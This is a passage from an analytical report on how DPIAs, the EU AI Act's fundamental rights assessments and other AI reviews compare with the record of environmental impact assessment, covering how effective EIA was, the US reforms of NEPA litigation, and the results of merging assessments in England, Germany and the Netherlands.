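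A DPO can still attend joint meetings, use a shared system description and comment on a combined draft. But the head of a merged risk team cannot tell the DPO to soften an objection so the team can present a common view. The DPO also should not decide which customer data the bank's agent may use and then advise on whether that decision was sound. The controller is responsible for the DPIA, while the DPO advises on it and monitors how the organisation carries it out. A small company that asks its DPO to write the whole DPIA loses much of the benefit of an independent opinion.

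The AI Act creates no equivalent officer for the FRIA, so an organisation could give the work to its privacy team. This would be convenient, but risky if the team knows little about rights other than privacy. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to require that assessors have relevant expertise in fundamental rights or get help from people who do. That expertise may be hard to find. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

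### One assessment for US federal agencies

The US government has gone further in combining the assessments its own agencies must make. Irigoyen and colleagues describe memorandum M-24-10 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which separated "rights-impacting" from "safety-impacting" AI. In April 2025 the office replaced it with M-25-21, which has a single category, "high-impact" AI. The category covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

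Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an AI impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, expected benefit, data quality, costs and possible effects, including those on privacy and civil rights. The agency must also plan when to reassess the system, obtain a review from someone in the agency who did not help develop it, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Other requirements include monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a written waiver.

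This assessment is integrated because one document covers rights, safety and cost, but it does not replace older duties. The E-Government Act of 2002 still requires a privacy impact assessment for many systems that handle identifiable information, and federal security law has its own process for authorising them. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so a private bank would not have to follow it.

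### International standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 standard for managing AI across an organisation, and companies can be certified against it. It distinguishes an AI risk assessment from an AI system impact assessment. The risk assessment covers anything that could affect the organisation's own objectives for AI, while the impact assessment covers how a system may affect individuals, groups and societies. The risk assessment also covers consequences for people and must take the impact assessment's results into account.

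Suppose the bank's agent wrongly refuses 200 refunds of £15 each. The bank keeps £3,000 it should have paid, and if few customers complain, it may rate the fault as minor in a risk register built around its own objectives. The harm is more serious for a customer who needed the £15 for food. An impact assessment is supposed to show that difference before anyone combines the results.

ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on how and when to carry out the impact assessment. An annex covers aligning it with other assessments, so that an organisation doesn't have to collect the same information again. The guidance is voluntary, and neither following it nor being certified under ISO/IEC 42001 exempts an organisation from a DPIA or an FRIA. Certification also doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised European standard.

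The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) allows more room for balancing. It names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. Senior and Taylor explain in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments* that an organisation has to balance these characteristics for the context in which the system is used, which may involve trade-offs. Validity and reliability are necessary for trustworthiness, while accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics. NIST gives the example that privacy-protecting techniques can make a model less accurate when data is scarce, which can affect fairness.

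NIST offers no formula for these choices but expects organisations to make them openly and justify them. That advice is useful for choosing among lawful options but a poor guide to whether an option is lawful, because better fairness or security cannot make up for processing personal data without a legal basis under the GDPR.

### The bank's agent under EU rules

If the bank operates in the EU, an agent that answers questions and decides on refunds is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because that use is not on the Act's list. In that case, the Act does not require a FRIA, an Article 9 risk management system, a conformity assessment or minimum log retention. The bank should still record its reasoning, because the Commission's guidance on classification was in draft when the Omnibus appeared (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

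Customers must still be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and the bank must still follow the EU's security rules for financial firms and the GDPR. The bank also almost certainly needs a DPIA. Under European regulators' guidelines, processing that shows two of nine signs of high risk usually requires one, and the agent shows at least three: it uses new technology, it handles financial data, and it does so on a large scale.

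But if the bank let the agent decide who may have an overdraft, that use would be on the Act's high-risk list, which includes assessing a person's creditworthiness. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only minor tasks, but never those that profile people, so the exemption would probably not apply. From 2 December 2027 the bank would need an FRIA as well as the DPIA. The Act would also settle part of the argument between the bank's security and privacy teams by requiring the bank to keep the agent's logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

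Both assessments could draw on one set of facts:

| Fact recorded once | Judgements that need it |
|---|---|
| The data that the agent can reach | Is each item necessary? What could an attacker extract? |
| Who writes the text that the agent reads | Could a stranger give it instructions? May the bank process that person's data? |
| What the agent can do without approval | What could a fault cost? Does the law require human review of the decision? |
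| Which customers it affects | Could it treat some groups worse? Which of their rights are at stake? |
| Who can stop it and handle complaints | Is the oversight adequate? Could the bank put a wrong decision right? |

As with the triage form, the bank should check these facts against its technical settings. Kumar reports in *The FRIA is coming* that privacy, security and compliance teams can usually describe an AI system's model, supplier and purpose, but are much less sure what the system can access once it is connected to email, personnel files or legal documents.

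One team could write down all the answers in the right-hand column, but it could not combine them into a single rating without losing information that the law requires. For example, the overdraft agent might leave a high risk to personal data, a moderate risk to equal treatment and a low security risk. The high risk to personal data would by itself require the bank to consult the data protection regulator before switching the agent on, but an overall rating of "medium" would not show this.

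## Did environmental impact assessments change project decisions?

The bank could complete both assessments of its overdraft agent, notify the right authorities and then launch the agent as planned. Researchers have rarely measured how often AI assessments leave such plans unchanged. They have much more evidence on environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of a project's likely environmental effects that officials receive before deciding whether to approve the project. Most of it suggests that EIA changes the details of many projects but seldom the decision to go ahead.

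### From screening to monitoring

EIA began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, trace the law to widespread recognition in the late 1960s that the government's actions were causing some of the country's serious environmental problems. The agencies responsible for dams, highways and energy facilities had no duty to account for the damage. NEPA requires a federal agency that proposes a major action with significant environmental effects to write a detailed statement about those effects and alternatives to the action.

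Suppose a government wants to build a highway through a city. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Screening: officials decide whether the highway needs a full assessment.
2. Scoping: specialists, other agencies and residents say which effects matter most, such as noise near a school.
3. Prediction: an acoustics specialist forecasts the noise, and other specialists forecast the effects on air, water and wildlife.
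4. Alternatives: the team compares the plan with other routes, a smaller road or no road.
5. Consultation: the agency publishes a draft, and the public and other agencies comment on it.
6. Decision: officials approve or reject the highway, often with conditions.
7. Monitoring: someone checks whether the noise matches the forecast and whether the builders put up the barriers they promised.

Screening does the same job as the triage of AI systems. Scoping resembles the bank's joint session on its agent.

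NEPA requires officials to consider a project's environmental effects, but they may still choose the noisiest route, so an agency can comply fully without changing any project. Congress recently wrote this into the statute. The U.S. Senate's *Substitute Amendment to Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the text behind a law signed in December 2026, describes the document that the procedure produces as informational and adds that nothing in NEPA "mandates a particular outcome".

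Morgan (2012), in *Environmental impact assessment*, searched a database of environmental law and found that 191 of the 193 members of the United Nations had a national law or an international commitment that referred to EIA. He finds it ironic that many countries copied NEPA's written statement but overlooked the environmental policy that the statement was meant to hold agencies to.

### What practitioners and planners reported

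In *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004) gathered the studies on whether environmental impact assessment affects decisions. Most were European, and three of the larger ones used quite different designs.

Sadler directed an international study, published in 1996 as *Environmental Assessment in a Changing World*, that drew on 324 questionnaires about EIA in general. Just over half came from members of the International Association for Impact Assessment, a professional body, and most of the others from practitioners, consultants and local authorities. Wood and Jones (1997) examined 40 individual planning decisions in the UK by reading the documents and interviewing planners, developers and consultants. Ten Heuvelhof and Nauta (1997) reported a telephone survey about 100 Dutch projects, with more than 600 responses.

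| Study | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadler | How influential is EIA in approval decisions? | Very 23%, moderately 46%, marginally 25%, not at all 2% |
| Sadler | How influential is it in the redesign of projects? | Very 14%, moderately 42%, marginally 32%, not at all 8% |
| Wood and Jones | How much did EIA influence the planning officer's recommendation? | Substantially or considerably 35%, moderately 26%, marginally 29%, not at all 5% |
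| Wood and Jones | What would have happened to the decision without EIA? | Reversed 3%, no difference 47%, same decision but without other benefits 50% |
| Ten Heuvelhof and Nauta | Did EIA have a clear impact? | Yes 79%, including an impact on design in 52% and on opinions in 68% |

The British planning officers said that EIA had at least a moderate influence in 61% of cases, but they believed that only one decision would have gone the other way without it. They also said that EIA had given them extra information and helped them set conditions for projects, which explains part of the gap.

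A single reversal also gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The published percentages fit 38 answers (1, 18 and 19). Even if every officer was right and the cases were typical of British planning, one reversal in 38 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 14%. On this evidence, EIA is unlikely to have reversed decisions often, but it might still have stopped a few of the most damaging projects.

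Outright rejection seems to be uncommon elsewhere too. Cashmore and colleagues also cite a 1996 survey of 14 jurisdictions by the Netherlands Commission for EIA. Six jurisdictions reported that no projects were rejected after assessment, and the other eight reported rejection rates between 1% and 20%.

Later surveys produced broadly similar results. *The Effectiveness of EIA as an Instrument for Environmental Governance* compared the Netherlands and the UK after some 25 years of European EIA rules, using a literature review and online surveys of professionals. EIA appeared about equally effective in bringing environmental concerns into decisions in both countries, although they govern differently. Runhaar, Gommers and colleagues (2019) ran a similar survey in Belgium for *The effectiveness of environmental assessment in Flanders* and found that project EIA was about as effective there as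 in the Netherlands, the UK and Denmark. Respondents in all four countries gave the legal requirement as the main reason for its effect. Like the earlier surveys, these relied on what practitioners believed.

### Why "influence" is more common than a changed approval

Some of the difference comes from the definition of influence. The Dutch figure of 79% includes all projects where EIA had a clear impact, whether on the design or on people's opinions. EIA affected the design in 52% of the projects, so in the other 27% it must have affected only opinions. Those changes in opinion may matter later, but they are not visible in the finished project.

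The method of measurement matters at least as much. In 1994 Dutch ministries published a study of ten assessments that judged effectiveness in three ways:

| Evidence that EIA affected the approval | Effective cases out of ten |
|---|---|
| Project documents show an effect | 2 |
| Documents and a reconstruction of the case show an effect | 4 |
| The people involved believe there was an effect | 6 |

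Every row covers the same projects, but the last row makes EIA look three times as effective as the first does. The documents may leave out real effects, since officials don't record every conversation. But people may also overestimate the value of work that took them months.

Wood and Jones found signs that people in the UK overestimated EIA's influence. Where people said that it was more than marginal, the summary reports on the proposals did not reflect it. Answers also depend on the respondent's role. In a British government study from 1996, 12 of 15 planning officers said that EIA had at least some influence on decisions, while only about 37% of the 22 outside consultees agreed and another 36% did not know. Emmelin, a critic, remarked that favourable verdicts from practitioners are what one would expect "an emerging profession to state".

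EIA can also improve a project that would have been approved anyway. In Wood and Jones's cases, 68% of projects changed at some stage, about twenty times the share of decisions that officers thought EIA had reversed. Cashmore and colleagues describe most such changes as fine tuning. A developer might plant trees to screen a quarry or restrict its working hours, but EIA seldom changed the quarry's location. Only 12% of Sadler's respondents called EIA very influential on where projects went, and only 18% said that it always or often avoided irreversible changes.

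None of these studies compared similar projects with and without an assessment. Such a comparison is difficult because the projects that escape EIA are usually smaller or less harmful. Researchers could compare projects just above and just below a legal size threshold, but some developers probably keep their plans below it to avoid an assessment, much as a product team might aim for a low triage score. With no comparison group, a planner has to guess what would have happened without the assessment.

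Without a comparison, studies of submitted projects can also miss EIA's successes, because a developer who expects a damaging plan to fail may never submit it. Suppose developers consider 100 projects, drop ten because they would not survive an assessment, and submit the other 90, of which officials reject three because of EIA. A study of the submitted projects would put the effect at 3 in 90, or 3.3%, but EIA stopped 13 of the original 100. Cashmore and colleagues report evidence of such deterrence but consider it extremely difficult to quantify. Self-reports probably still exaggerate EIA's effect on submitted projects.

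People also disagree about what would count as success. Hochstetler (2017) explains in *Environmental impact assessment* that businesses in Brazil call EIA ineffective because it takes time and money, while environmental and community activists call it ineffective because it does not achieve the outcomes they want. Neither side gives officials much credit for improving the procedure. An AI review could easily face the same conflicting complaints. The bank's product managers would object to a three-week delay, while its ethics team would object that the launch went ahead anyway. A form that was quicker to complete would satisfy only the managers.

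### Predictions that few people checked

An assessment can influence a decision and still be wrong. Ortolano and Shepherd cite surveys of EIA methods which found that specialists relied heavily on professional judgement and made predictions too vague to validate. When specialists did use mathematical models, they often said so little about the assumptions that readers could not trace errors. Most of Sadler's respondents thought EIA was at least moderately successful at identifying ways to reduce harm, but only marginally successful, or unsuccessful, at making verifiable predictions and advising on alternatives.

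A resident with a sound meter could check the prediction that "average daytime noise at the school will stay below 55 decibels", but could hardly disprove the statement that "the road may increase noise in the area". Similarly, the bank's safety reviewer could write that the agent "may occasionally refuse valid claims", or predict that it will refuse fewer than one valid claim in 200 during its first three months. The bank could learn about the quality of its reviews only from the more specific prediction.

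The promised measures to reduce harm have received little more scrutiny than the predictions. *Environmental impact assessments around the world do not meet scientific standards* reviews judgements of significance in EIA reports. The consultants who wrote the reports made most of these judgements and did not clearly explain them. They often assumed without evidence that measures to reduce harm would work, even when the description was ambiguous or it was unclear whether anyone would carry them out. According to Ortolano and Shepherd, few EIA programmes required developers to carry out such measures, and few researchers had checked whether they did.

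Decision-makers can also be satisfied with weak reports. In a British study by Kobus and Lee, planning officers considered 70% of the EIA reports satisfactory, but fewer than a quarter met a standard set of quality criteria. The officers asked for more information in about 70% of cases, apparently whether or not they had found the report adequate. Their approval of a report was therefore a poor measure of its quality and usefulness.

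Even a good report can go out of date before construction starts. In half of the cases examined by another British researcher, Frost, developers changed the design after publishing the EIA report. If a road's route changes, for example, a noise barrier correctly placed for the old route might not protect anyone along the new one.

### How an assessment can change a project

An assessment can change a project before the report exists, because a developer who knows that one is coming can move a road away from a wetland while this still costs little. In the study by Wood and Jones, 31% of the projects changed only before the report was published, and 16% changed only afterwards. Ortolano and Shepherd warn that many assessments start too late for this, after the sponsor has made the important choices and occasionally after construction has begun, so EIA usually produces measures to soften a project's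 effects instead of a different project. Sadler's four conditions for an effective assessment are early timing, clear instructions, good information and decision-makers who are willing to listen.

Officials set consent conditions later, when they approve a project. They might allow a quarry but limit its hours, or require the operator to restore the land. Almost three-quarters of Sadler's respondents considered EIA very or moderately influential in setting such conditions. This influence on conditions may be EIA's most useful contribution where refusal is politically unlikely. Conditions also suit AI systems, because the bank can limit refunds to £50 or require human approval above that amount. But someone has to enforce them, and a limit offers little protection if the product team can remove it after launch.

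Making an assessment public gives other people a chance to intervene. A proposed dam on the Liwu River in Taiwan would have destroyed a treasured landscape. The first assessment used a scoring system that assigned a number to the loss of scenery, and opponents ridiculed it. After a second, independent assessment and a fresh review of the economics, the government halted the dam and made the area a national park. Ortolano and Shepherd use this case to show how controversial overall scores can be. It also shows that even a poor assessment can do some good if critics can see its flaws. If the bank kept a similar score in an internal file, only the people who had approved the method would see it.

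Publishing an assessment does not guarantee that it will influence the decision. France required environmental assessment for many projects, but technical specialists and civil servants dominated the decisions, and public participation had little effect. Campaign groups gained more influence when they began appealing to administrative tribunals.

In the US, courts have been the strongest outside check on agencies' environmental impact statements. Citizens and campaign groups can sue an agency that leaves an effect out of its statement, which gives the agency a reason to investigate effects it would prefer to ignore. Lawsuits can also delay projects. *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (Joule Post, 2026) cites a study by the research institute Resources for the Future of solar and wind projects that had completed a full environmental impact statement. Nearly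 a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects faced lawsuits. The projects that were sued took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the others.

Lawsuits probably did not cause all of that 15-month difference, because opponents are more likely to sue over large or controversial projects, which may take longer anyway. Joule Post also cites a Breakthrough Institute review of 387 NEPA cases in federal appeals courts. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation still delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years. Delay gives opponents leverage even when they lose, so a developer may agree to a better design to avoid a lawsuit. But an agency may also add hundreds of pages to its assessment that protect it in court and do nothing for the environment.

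Independent reviewers can provide a check without a lawsuit. In Ontario, the environment minister usually referred controversial projects to an Environmental Assessment Board, which held public hearings and made a decision that only the Cabinet could overturn. The board's authority was as important as its expertise. In the Philippines under President Marcos, the environmental agency tried to influence decisions that economic ministries normally made, and the ministries obstructed the whole EIA programme. In Kenya, the environmental unit managed to promote EIA only for private industrial projects with no connection to the powerful ministries. A company's ethics reviewers might similarly be free to examine minor products but not the one that brings in most of the revenue.

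Cashmore and colleagues think the main obstacle is that EIA usually reaches decision-makers as a separate report, at the end of a process conducted without it. They would pay more attention to who decides, when they decide, and what information they need. This diagnosis also supports merging assessments with one another and with planning, although a report that covers more subjects can still arrive too late.

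### The United States weakens the courts' role

On 29 May 2025, the US Supreme Court narrowed the scope of NEPA in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah. Buffa, O’Connor and colleagues (2025), in *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*, explain that a lower court had faulted the federal Surface Transportation Board for its treatment of the oil drilling and refining at either end of the line. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch taking no part, that the board did not have to consider the effects of the drilling or refining when it approved the railway.

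The Court also told judges to respect an agency's choice of which effects to study. It called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. Critics of NEPA lawsuits welcomed the ruling. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a weapon against infrastructure, although the Supreme Court had never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge.

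The ruling gives agencies much more freedom to keep the review of a project narrow. This limits delay, but it can leave the connections between projects unexamined. If the bank followed the same rule, the reviewers of its refund agent could leave out the payment system, and the question of who owned the account might go unchecked.

Congress went further in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. Joule Post describes the main changes to lawsuits over environmental reviews:

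| | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for suing | Up to six years | 150 days |
| If the court finds a flawed review | It could cancel the approval or halt construction | It can only send the review back, and the project may proceed in the meantime |
| Who may sue | Anyone who claims an injury from the decision | Those who raised the issue during the comment period and allege direct harm |

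A court also can't issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to stop work, based only on a possible NEPA violation. These rules took effect at signing, but the requirement to have commented applies only if the comment period falls after that date. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

The Act also affects the earlier steps. Under the bill as introduced in September 2026, "functionally equivalent" state, tribal or other federal reviews could replace a NEPA review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, objected in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* that it set no standard for judging whether the state and tribal substitutes were adequate. EU lawmakers have mostly not let one AI assessment replace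 another in this way.

Geman (2026) reported in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* that energy companies, manufacturers and many trade unions supported the bill, while many environmental advocates and several tribal groups opposed it. Renewable energy developers' support is understandable, since lawsuits had delayed wind and solar projects as well as pipelines.

The new remedy may matter more than the new time limit, which has attracted the most attention. Bookbinder considers 150 days more than enough for anyone who has followed the review, but he worries that courts can no longer impose serious consequences for ignoring the law. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, makes the same objection for the campaign group Earthjustice. If construction continues while the agency corrects its statement, builders may drain a wetland before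 the corrected version is finished.

The requirement to comment could help by giving opponents a reason to raise problems early, while the developer can still change the design. But people who didn't hear about a project in time, or couldn't have foreseen the harm, will lose their right to sue.

The Act may eventually produce better evidence on the role of courts. If agencies wrote careful statements mainly because they feared losing approvals, the quality of the statements and the number of design changes should fall after December 2026. Researchers would have to separate this effect from those of the Supreme Court ruling, the shorter deadlines and the exemptions, which all came within about 18 months.

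### What carries over to AI

Scholars of algorithmic impact assessment, which examines the likely effects of an automated system before or during its use, have treated EIA as a model for some time. In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) focus more on the relationships EIA creates than on its forms. A developer answers to a regulator, and members of the public can go to court if the regulator accepts a poor assessment. They argue that without the public as a third party, a regulator that depends on a company's cooperation and information will gradually adopt the company's view of what is adequate.

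This argument fits the environmental record fairly well. EIA gained influence in France when campaigners used tribunals, and failed to in Kenya and the Philippines when powerful ministries resisted. But Metcalf and colleagues wrote before the *Seven County* decision and the 2026 Act, and an AI law copied from NEPA today would give courts a much weaker role. For the public to be able to enforce the duty, lawmakers would have to specify who can sue and whether a court can suspend the system.

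A more basic difference is that an agency has to publish a draft environmental statement and accept comments, whereas a company can usually keep its AI review secret. Developers write the documentation and decide which effects it covers, and trade secrecy law often protects what they leave out. Canada's published assessments are an exception, and they allowed outsiders to question the low ratings given to the visa system. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) goes to a public authority, but this does not give customers the right to read and challenge a draft.

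Companies may even have a reason to avoid investigating harms. Metcalf and colleagues point out that a company can be liable for failing to act on a danger it knew about or could have foreseen. A detailed assessment could then become evidence against the company that commissioned it. A legal duty to investigate specific harms would reduce this incentive, because failing to investigate them would itself be a breach.

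People affected by an AI system also have more trouble finding one another. Residents near a proposed highway can meet in a school hall. A customer whose refund the bank's agent wrongly refuses may think it is an isolated mistake, even if thousands of others have had the same experience. US courts generally require proof of harm to a particular person. Metcalf and colleagues mention Robert Williams, who sued after police in Detroit wrongly arrested him with the help of facial recognition. He could sue because the system had injured him personally, and belonging to a group that its training data served badly would not have been enough.

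Software also changes far more often than a highway does. An environmental statement describes a project that will stay in roughly the same place for decades, yet half of Frost's projects changed after the report. A review of the bank's agent could go out of date within months, so the bank would have to repeat the review, like its triage, after each major change and keep the right to withdraw approval after release.

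In other respects AI is easier to assess, so weak follow-up in EIA is a poor reason to accept it in AI. The bank can release its agent to 1% of its customers, compare the agent's refusals with those of human staff, and switch it off if the reviewers' predictions prove wrong. A dam can't be built both with and without an assessment to compare the results. The bank also already has the logs, whereas an environmental agency may need years of fieldwork to check a forecast about fish.

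The bank can also check whether its reviews change anything without relying on memory. Before a review starts, the product manager would record the planned refund limit, data access and launch date, and any designs the team had already dropped as unlikely to pass. Someone outside the team would compare this record with the agent as released and ask the reviewers which differences they had requested. The comparison would still miss some of the reviews' deterrent effect, and a manager could exaggerate the original plan to make later concessions look generous. Even so, it would give the bank a better estimate of substantive effectiveness than asking the reviewers years later how influential they had been.

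## What happened when environmental assessments were merged with others?

Many other kinds of assessment followed EIA. A road or housing plan may now need separate assessments of its effects on health, equality, cultural heritage and protected habitats, so planners had to decide whether to combine their reviews long before AI teams did. English councils merged several assessments into one appraisal, the Netherlands used a merged procedure for draft laws and a separate one for projects, and many German local authorities kept their assessments separate. The results favour linking assessments over merging them completely, but few researchers isolated the effect of merging from other differences between the cases.

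### The argument for integration

*Strengthening impact assessment* (Morrison-Saunders, Pope and colleagues, 2014) listed more than 40 types of impact assessment, including ones for gender, tourism, water and threatened languages. Three of these were integrated assessments under slightly different names, so attempts to merge the others had made the list longer. Fischer cites Vanclay, who had found over 100 types ten years earlier. Some of this growth has little to do with need. Morrison-Saunders and colleagues quote Sheate's remark that specialists often prefer inventing a tool to adapting an old one, because they can name the new one and claim some credit for it.

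They argue that this variety has made impact assessment worse. Officials receive many separate studies that repeat one another, and nobody has combined the findings. Members of the public complain that they don't have time to read the reports and respond, so the process loses some of its best critics. Specialists can't keep up with the literature of neighbouring fields and have little career incentive to try. People also tend to fall back on simple ways of deciding when they face too much complexity, so another report could leave officials less well informed.

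Morrison-Saunders and colleagues propose a milder remedy than the word "integration" suggests. A scoping stage would first pick out the few issues that matter for the project and drop the rest, along with the specialists who study them. The remaining specialists would then work closely together and inform one another's findings. At the bank, this would resemble the joint session on the refund agent, followed by work from only the teams identified there. The bank would not need a single rating or a team of generalists.

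One objection to broad assessments is that they treat some subjects badly. In 1993 Glasson and Heaney called social and economic effects "the poor relations" in British environmental statements. Later studies found little improvement, and other researchers made similar complaints about heritage, health and ecology. Morrison-Saunders and colleagues reply that any specialist can find gaps in a chapter that has to be short, and that good scoping will bring in the right experts and leave out the superfluous ones. This reply works well for subjects that are irrelevant to a project, but it is less convincing for a relevant subject that gets three pages. The people doing the scoping also may not recognise a health problem unless one of them is a health specialist.

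Another objection is that separate environmental assessments serve as advocacy for the environment, balancing the case for development that officials already hear. A merged assessment also includes the economic benefits, so officials may count them twice. Suppose a quarry would bring economic gains worth 5 points and environmental losses worth 7. A merged assessment scores it at −2. If councillors then read about the same gains in the developer's application and add another 5 points, they reach +3, and the quarry appears to be worth approving. With a separate environmental report, they would set −7 against the developer's +5 and reach the correct total of −2.

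Morrison-Saunders had raised this problem himself in a 2006 paper with Fischer. The 2014 reply is that everyone should agree on the assessment's purpose at the start, to avoid the argument later. That would help if the participants negotiated as equals, but a powerful participant can influence the choice of purpose as easily as the conclusion.

The objection also has a democratic version, which is that assessors who balance gains against losses inside their report are making a choice that belongs to elected representatives. Morrison-Saunders and colleagues reply that experts may properly improve a design before politicians see it, since the politicians still decide whether it goes ahead. The last problem they discuss is that experts from different fields often don't understand one another's terms or methods. They have no solution to this and describe it as a continuing challenge for any kind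 of assessment.

Their case rests mainly on professional experience, with examples from the literature, and they invited other specialists to respond. *International perspectives on the strengthening of impact assessment through integration and focus* (Retief, Bond and colleagues, 2014) summarises the eight responses, written by twelve authors from nine countries. Vanclay wanted more collaboration rather than more integration. Sánchez warned that legislation and the fear of lawsuits could be obstacles, much as EU law limits how far a company can merge its DPIA and FRIA. Cashmore and Morgan doubted that impact assessment was under any particular threat.

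Cashmore and Morgan also had a better explanation for the long list of types. A separate name gives a subject an identity and a boundary, and signals that it is important enough to stand apart from environmental concerns. Retief and colleagues accept that names are partly expressions of power. A group that gives up its own assessment in a merger therefore also gives up some standing. If the bank's ethics review became a page in a "product risk report", product managers might lose their main reason to talk to the ethics team.

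The only problem all the respondents agreed on was that the profession needed to demonstrate its effectiveness better. The argument about merging has continued. EUPHA's *Round table on IA integration*, a session for European public health specialists, asked whether health should have its own assessment or be part of the others.

### A curved relationship in English planning

English planning regulations are the closest thing to a test. They require councils to carry out a sustainability appraisal of their spatial plans, which set out where homes, roads and businesses may go. Bond and Morrison-Saunders (2009) chose this procedure as a prominent example of an integrated assessment of environmental, social and economic effects. An EU directive required an environmental assessment of such plans, but as Hayes (2012) notes in *SEA in Scotland, SA in England → Sustainability?*, it did not prescribe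 a method, and each nation of the UK could choose its own. England put the environmental assessment inside the sustainability appraisal.

Oldham Council, near Manchester, combines the sustainability appraisal and environmental assessment of its draft local plan with assessments of equalities, health and protected habitats in a single "Integrated Assessment".

Tajima and Fischer (2013), in *Should different impact assessment instruments be integrated?*, identified the other assessments that councils used alongside sustainability appraisal. They then examined how far councils had integrated these in process, output and assessors, and how much the results influenced decisions. More integration was associated with more influence up to a point, beyond which each assessment appeared to have less effect, especially where councils had merged the procedures.

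Tajima and Fischer attribute this to the balancing function of sustainability appraisal, which comes to dominate the assessments merged into it. For example, a health assessment might find that 500 planned homes beside a ring road would expose their residents to polluted air. A separate health report would probably recommend moving the homes. In a merged table, the finding becomes a minus sign in the health row, next to two plus signs for housing and one for employment, and the council can accurately describe the plan as positive overall without having to do anything about the pollution.

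Merged procedures did the most harm, which is surprising because a shared timetable looks less dangerous than a merged report, which lets one concern offset another, or a merged team, which may lack experts. One possible reason is that a separate procedure gives an assessment its own consultation and deadline, when somebody has to respond to it, and a full merger removes these. If this is right, the bank could safely share an intake form and a description of the agent, but each team should keep a separate point at which managers must answer its findings.

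Fischer describes the relationship between integration and effectiveness in England as parabolic, and draws it as a curve running from independent to linked to integrated assessments. Effectiveness is highest for linked assessments, which stay separate but connect at some stages, such as public consultation.

The evidence supports a middle course better than it supports a particular curve. A parabola can pass exactly through the averages of any three categories, so the shape means only that linked assessments did better than the other two groups. Even if integration made no difference and the groups were the same size, the middle group would have the highest average about one time in three by luck. A researcher would need many plans in each group, or very large differences between the groups, to rule this out. Three categories also couldn't show where linking turns into too much integration,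 which a council or a bank would most like to know.

The councils also chose their own arrangements. A council with a small budget might merge its assessments to save money and then ignore the findings because it had no staff to act on them. An assessment with strong legal backing might stay separate and influence the plan because of the law rather than the separation. Either pattern would make integration look harmful even if it had no effect. Effectiveness also means influence on decisions in the 2013 study but reaching stated policy goals in Fischer's chapter, and an assessment can achieve either without the other.

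Fischer had also urged caution about integration for a decade before the study appeared, so confirmation from other researchers would be valuable. He cites one similar result, Smith's 2009 doctoral thesis on integrating spatial and transport planning, but Smith wrote it at Liverpool, Fischer's own university. The English study is still more useful than most evidence on merging because it compares assessments of the same kind of plan under the same national rules.

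Ten years earlier, consultants had recommended something close to the middle of the curve for practical reasons. In *Integrated Appraisal Methods*, Eales, Smith and colleagues (2003) advised Britain's Environment Agency on how to assess its own policies and plans. They reviewed the literature, held workshops with staff and studied two cases: a policy on burning off gas from landfill sites and a plan for taking water from rivers in East Hampshire. They concluded that the agency should screen each proposal against one checklist of economic, social and environmental concerns, then examine the significant effects with specialist methods.

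Eales and colleagues expected this to preserve the depth that a fully merged appraisal could lose when money was short. But they also recognized that staff could come to regard the checklist as sufficient, leaving the agency with many superficial appraisals. The same could happen with the bank's triage form, particularly if a product team could treat a low score as approval. Eales and colleagues considered the "acid test" of an integrated appraisal to be whether it had influenced the decision and led to a more sustainable outcome, but their report was a set of recommendations and did not apply that test.

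### Separate assessments without links

Assessments can also be too isolated. Germany's local assessments were often thorough but not always consistent with one another. Fischer traces their isolation to the federal constitution, which gives different administrations clearly defined responsibilities and considerable autonomy.

A health department might ignore traffic noise measurements, for example, because another department made them for a transport plan. Fischer recommends that assessments share this kind of background information even if they share nothing else. He also recommends that they consider the same alternatives. If transport officials compare routes A and B while environmental officials compare B and C, the council can weigh both transport and environmental effects only for route B.

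These findings support giving assessors the same facts more than having them reach a joint conclusion. The German departments had enough expertise, and a merged rating would not have improved their noise measurements. The bank would fail in the same way if its privacy team assessed an agent with read-only access while its security team assessed a version that could make payments. Even if each review were excellent, the bank would have no complete review of either version.

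Germany is also a useful check on the English result. Independent assessments did poorly on the English curve, but the German ones were often thorough. These findings are compatible because a thorough assessment can still have little influence. However, German towns can't be placed on a curve for English plans, because the two countries have different planning laws and different relations between departments.

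### Merged assessments of laws and policies

The Netherlands provides apparently strong but thinly supported evidence against merging. Fischer describes the e-test, a check on draft laws, as popular but largely ineffective, and the EIA as unpopular but rather effective. This contrast comes mainly from a 2005 paper by Verheem, subtitled "a personal reflection".

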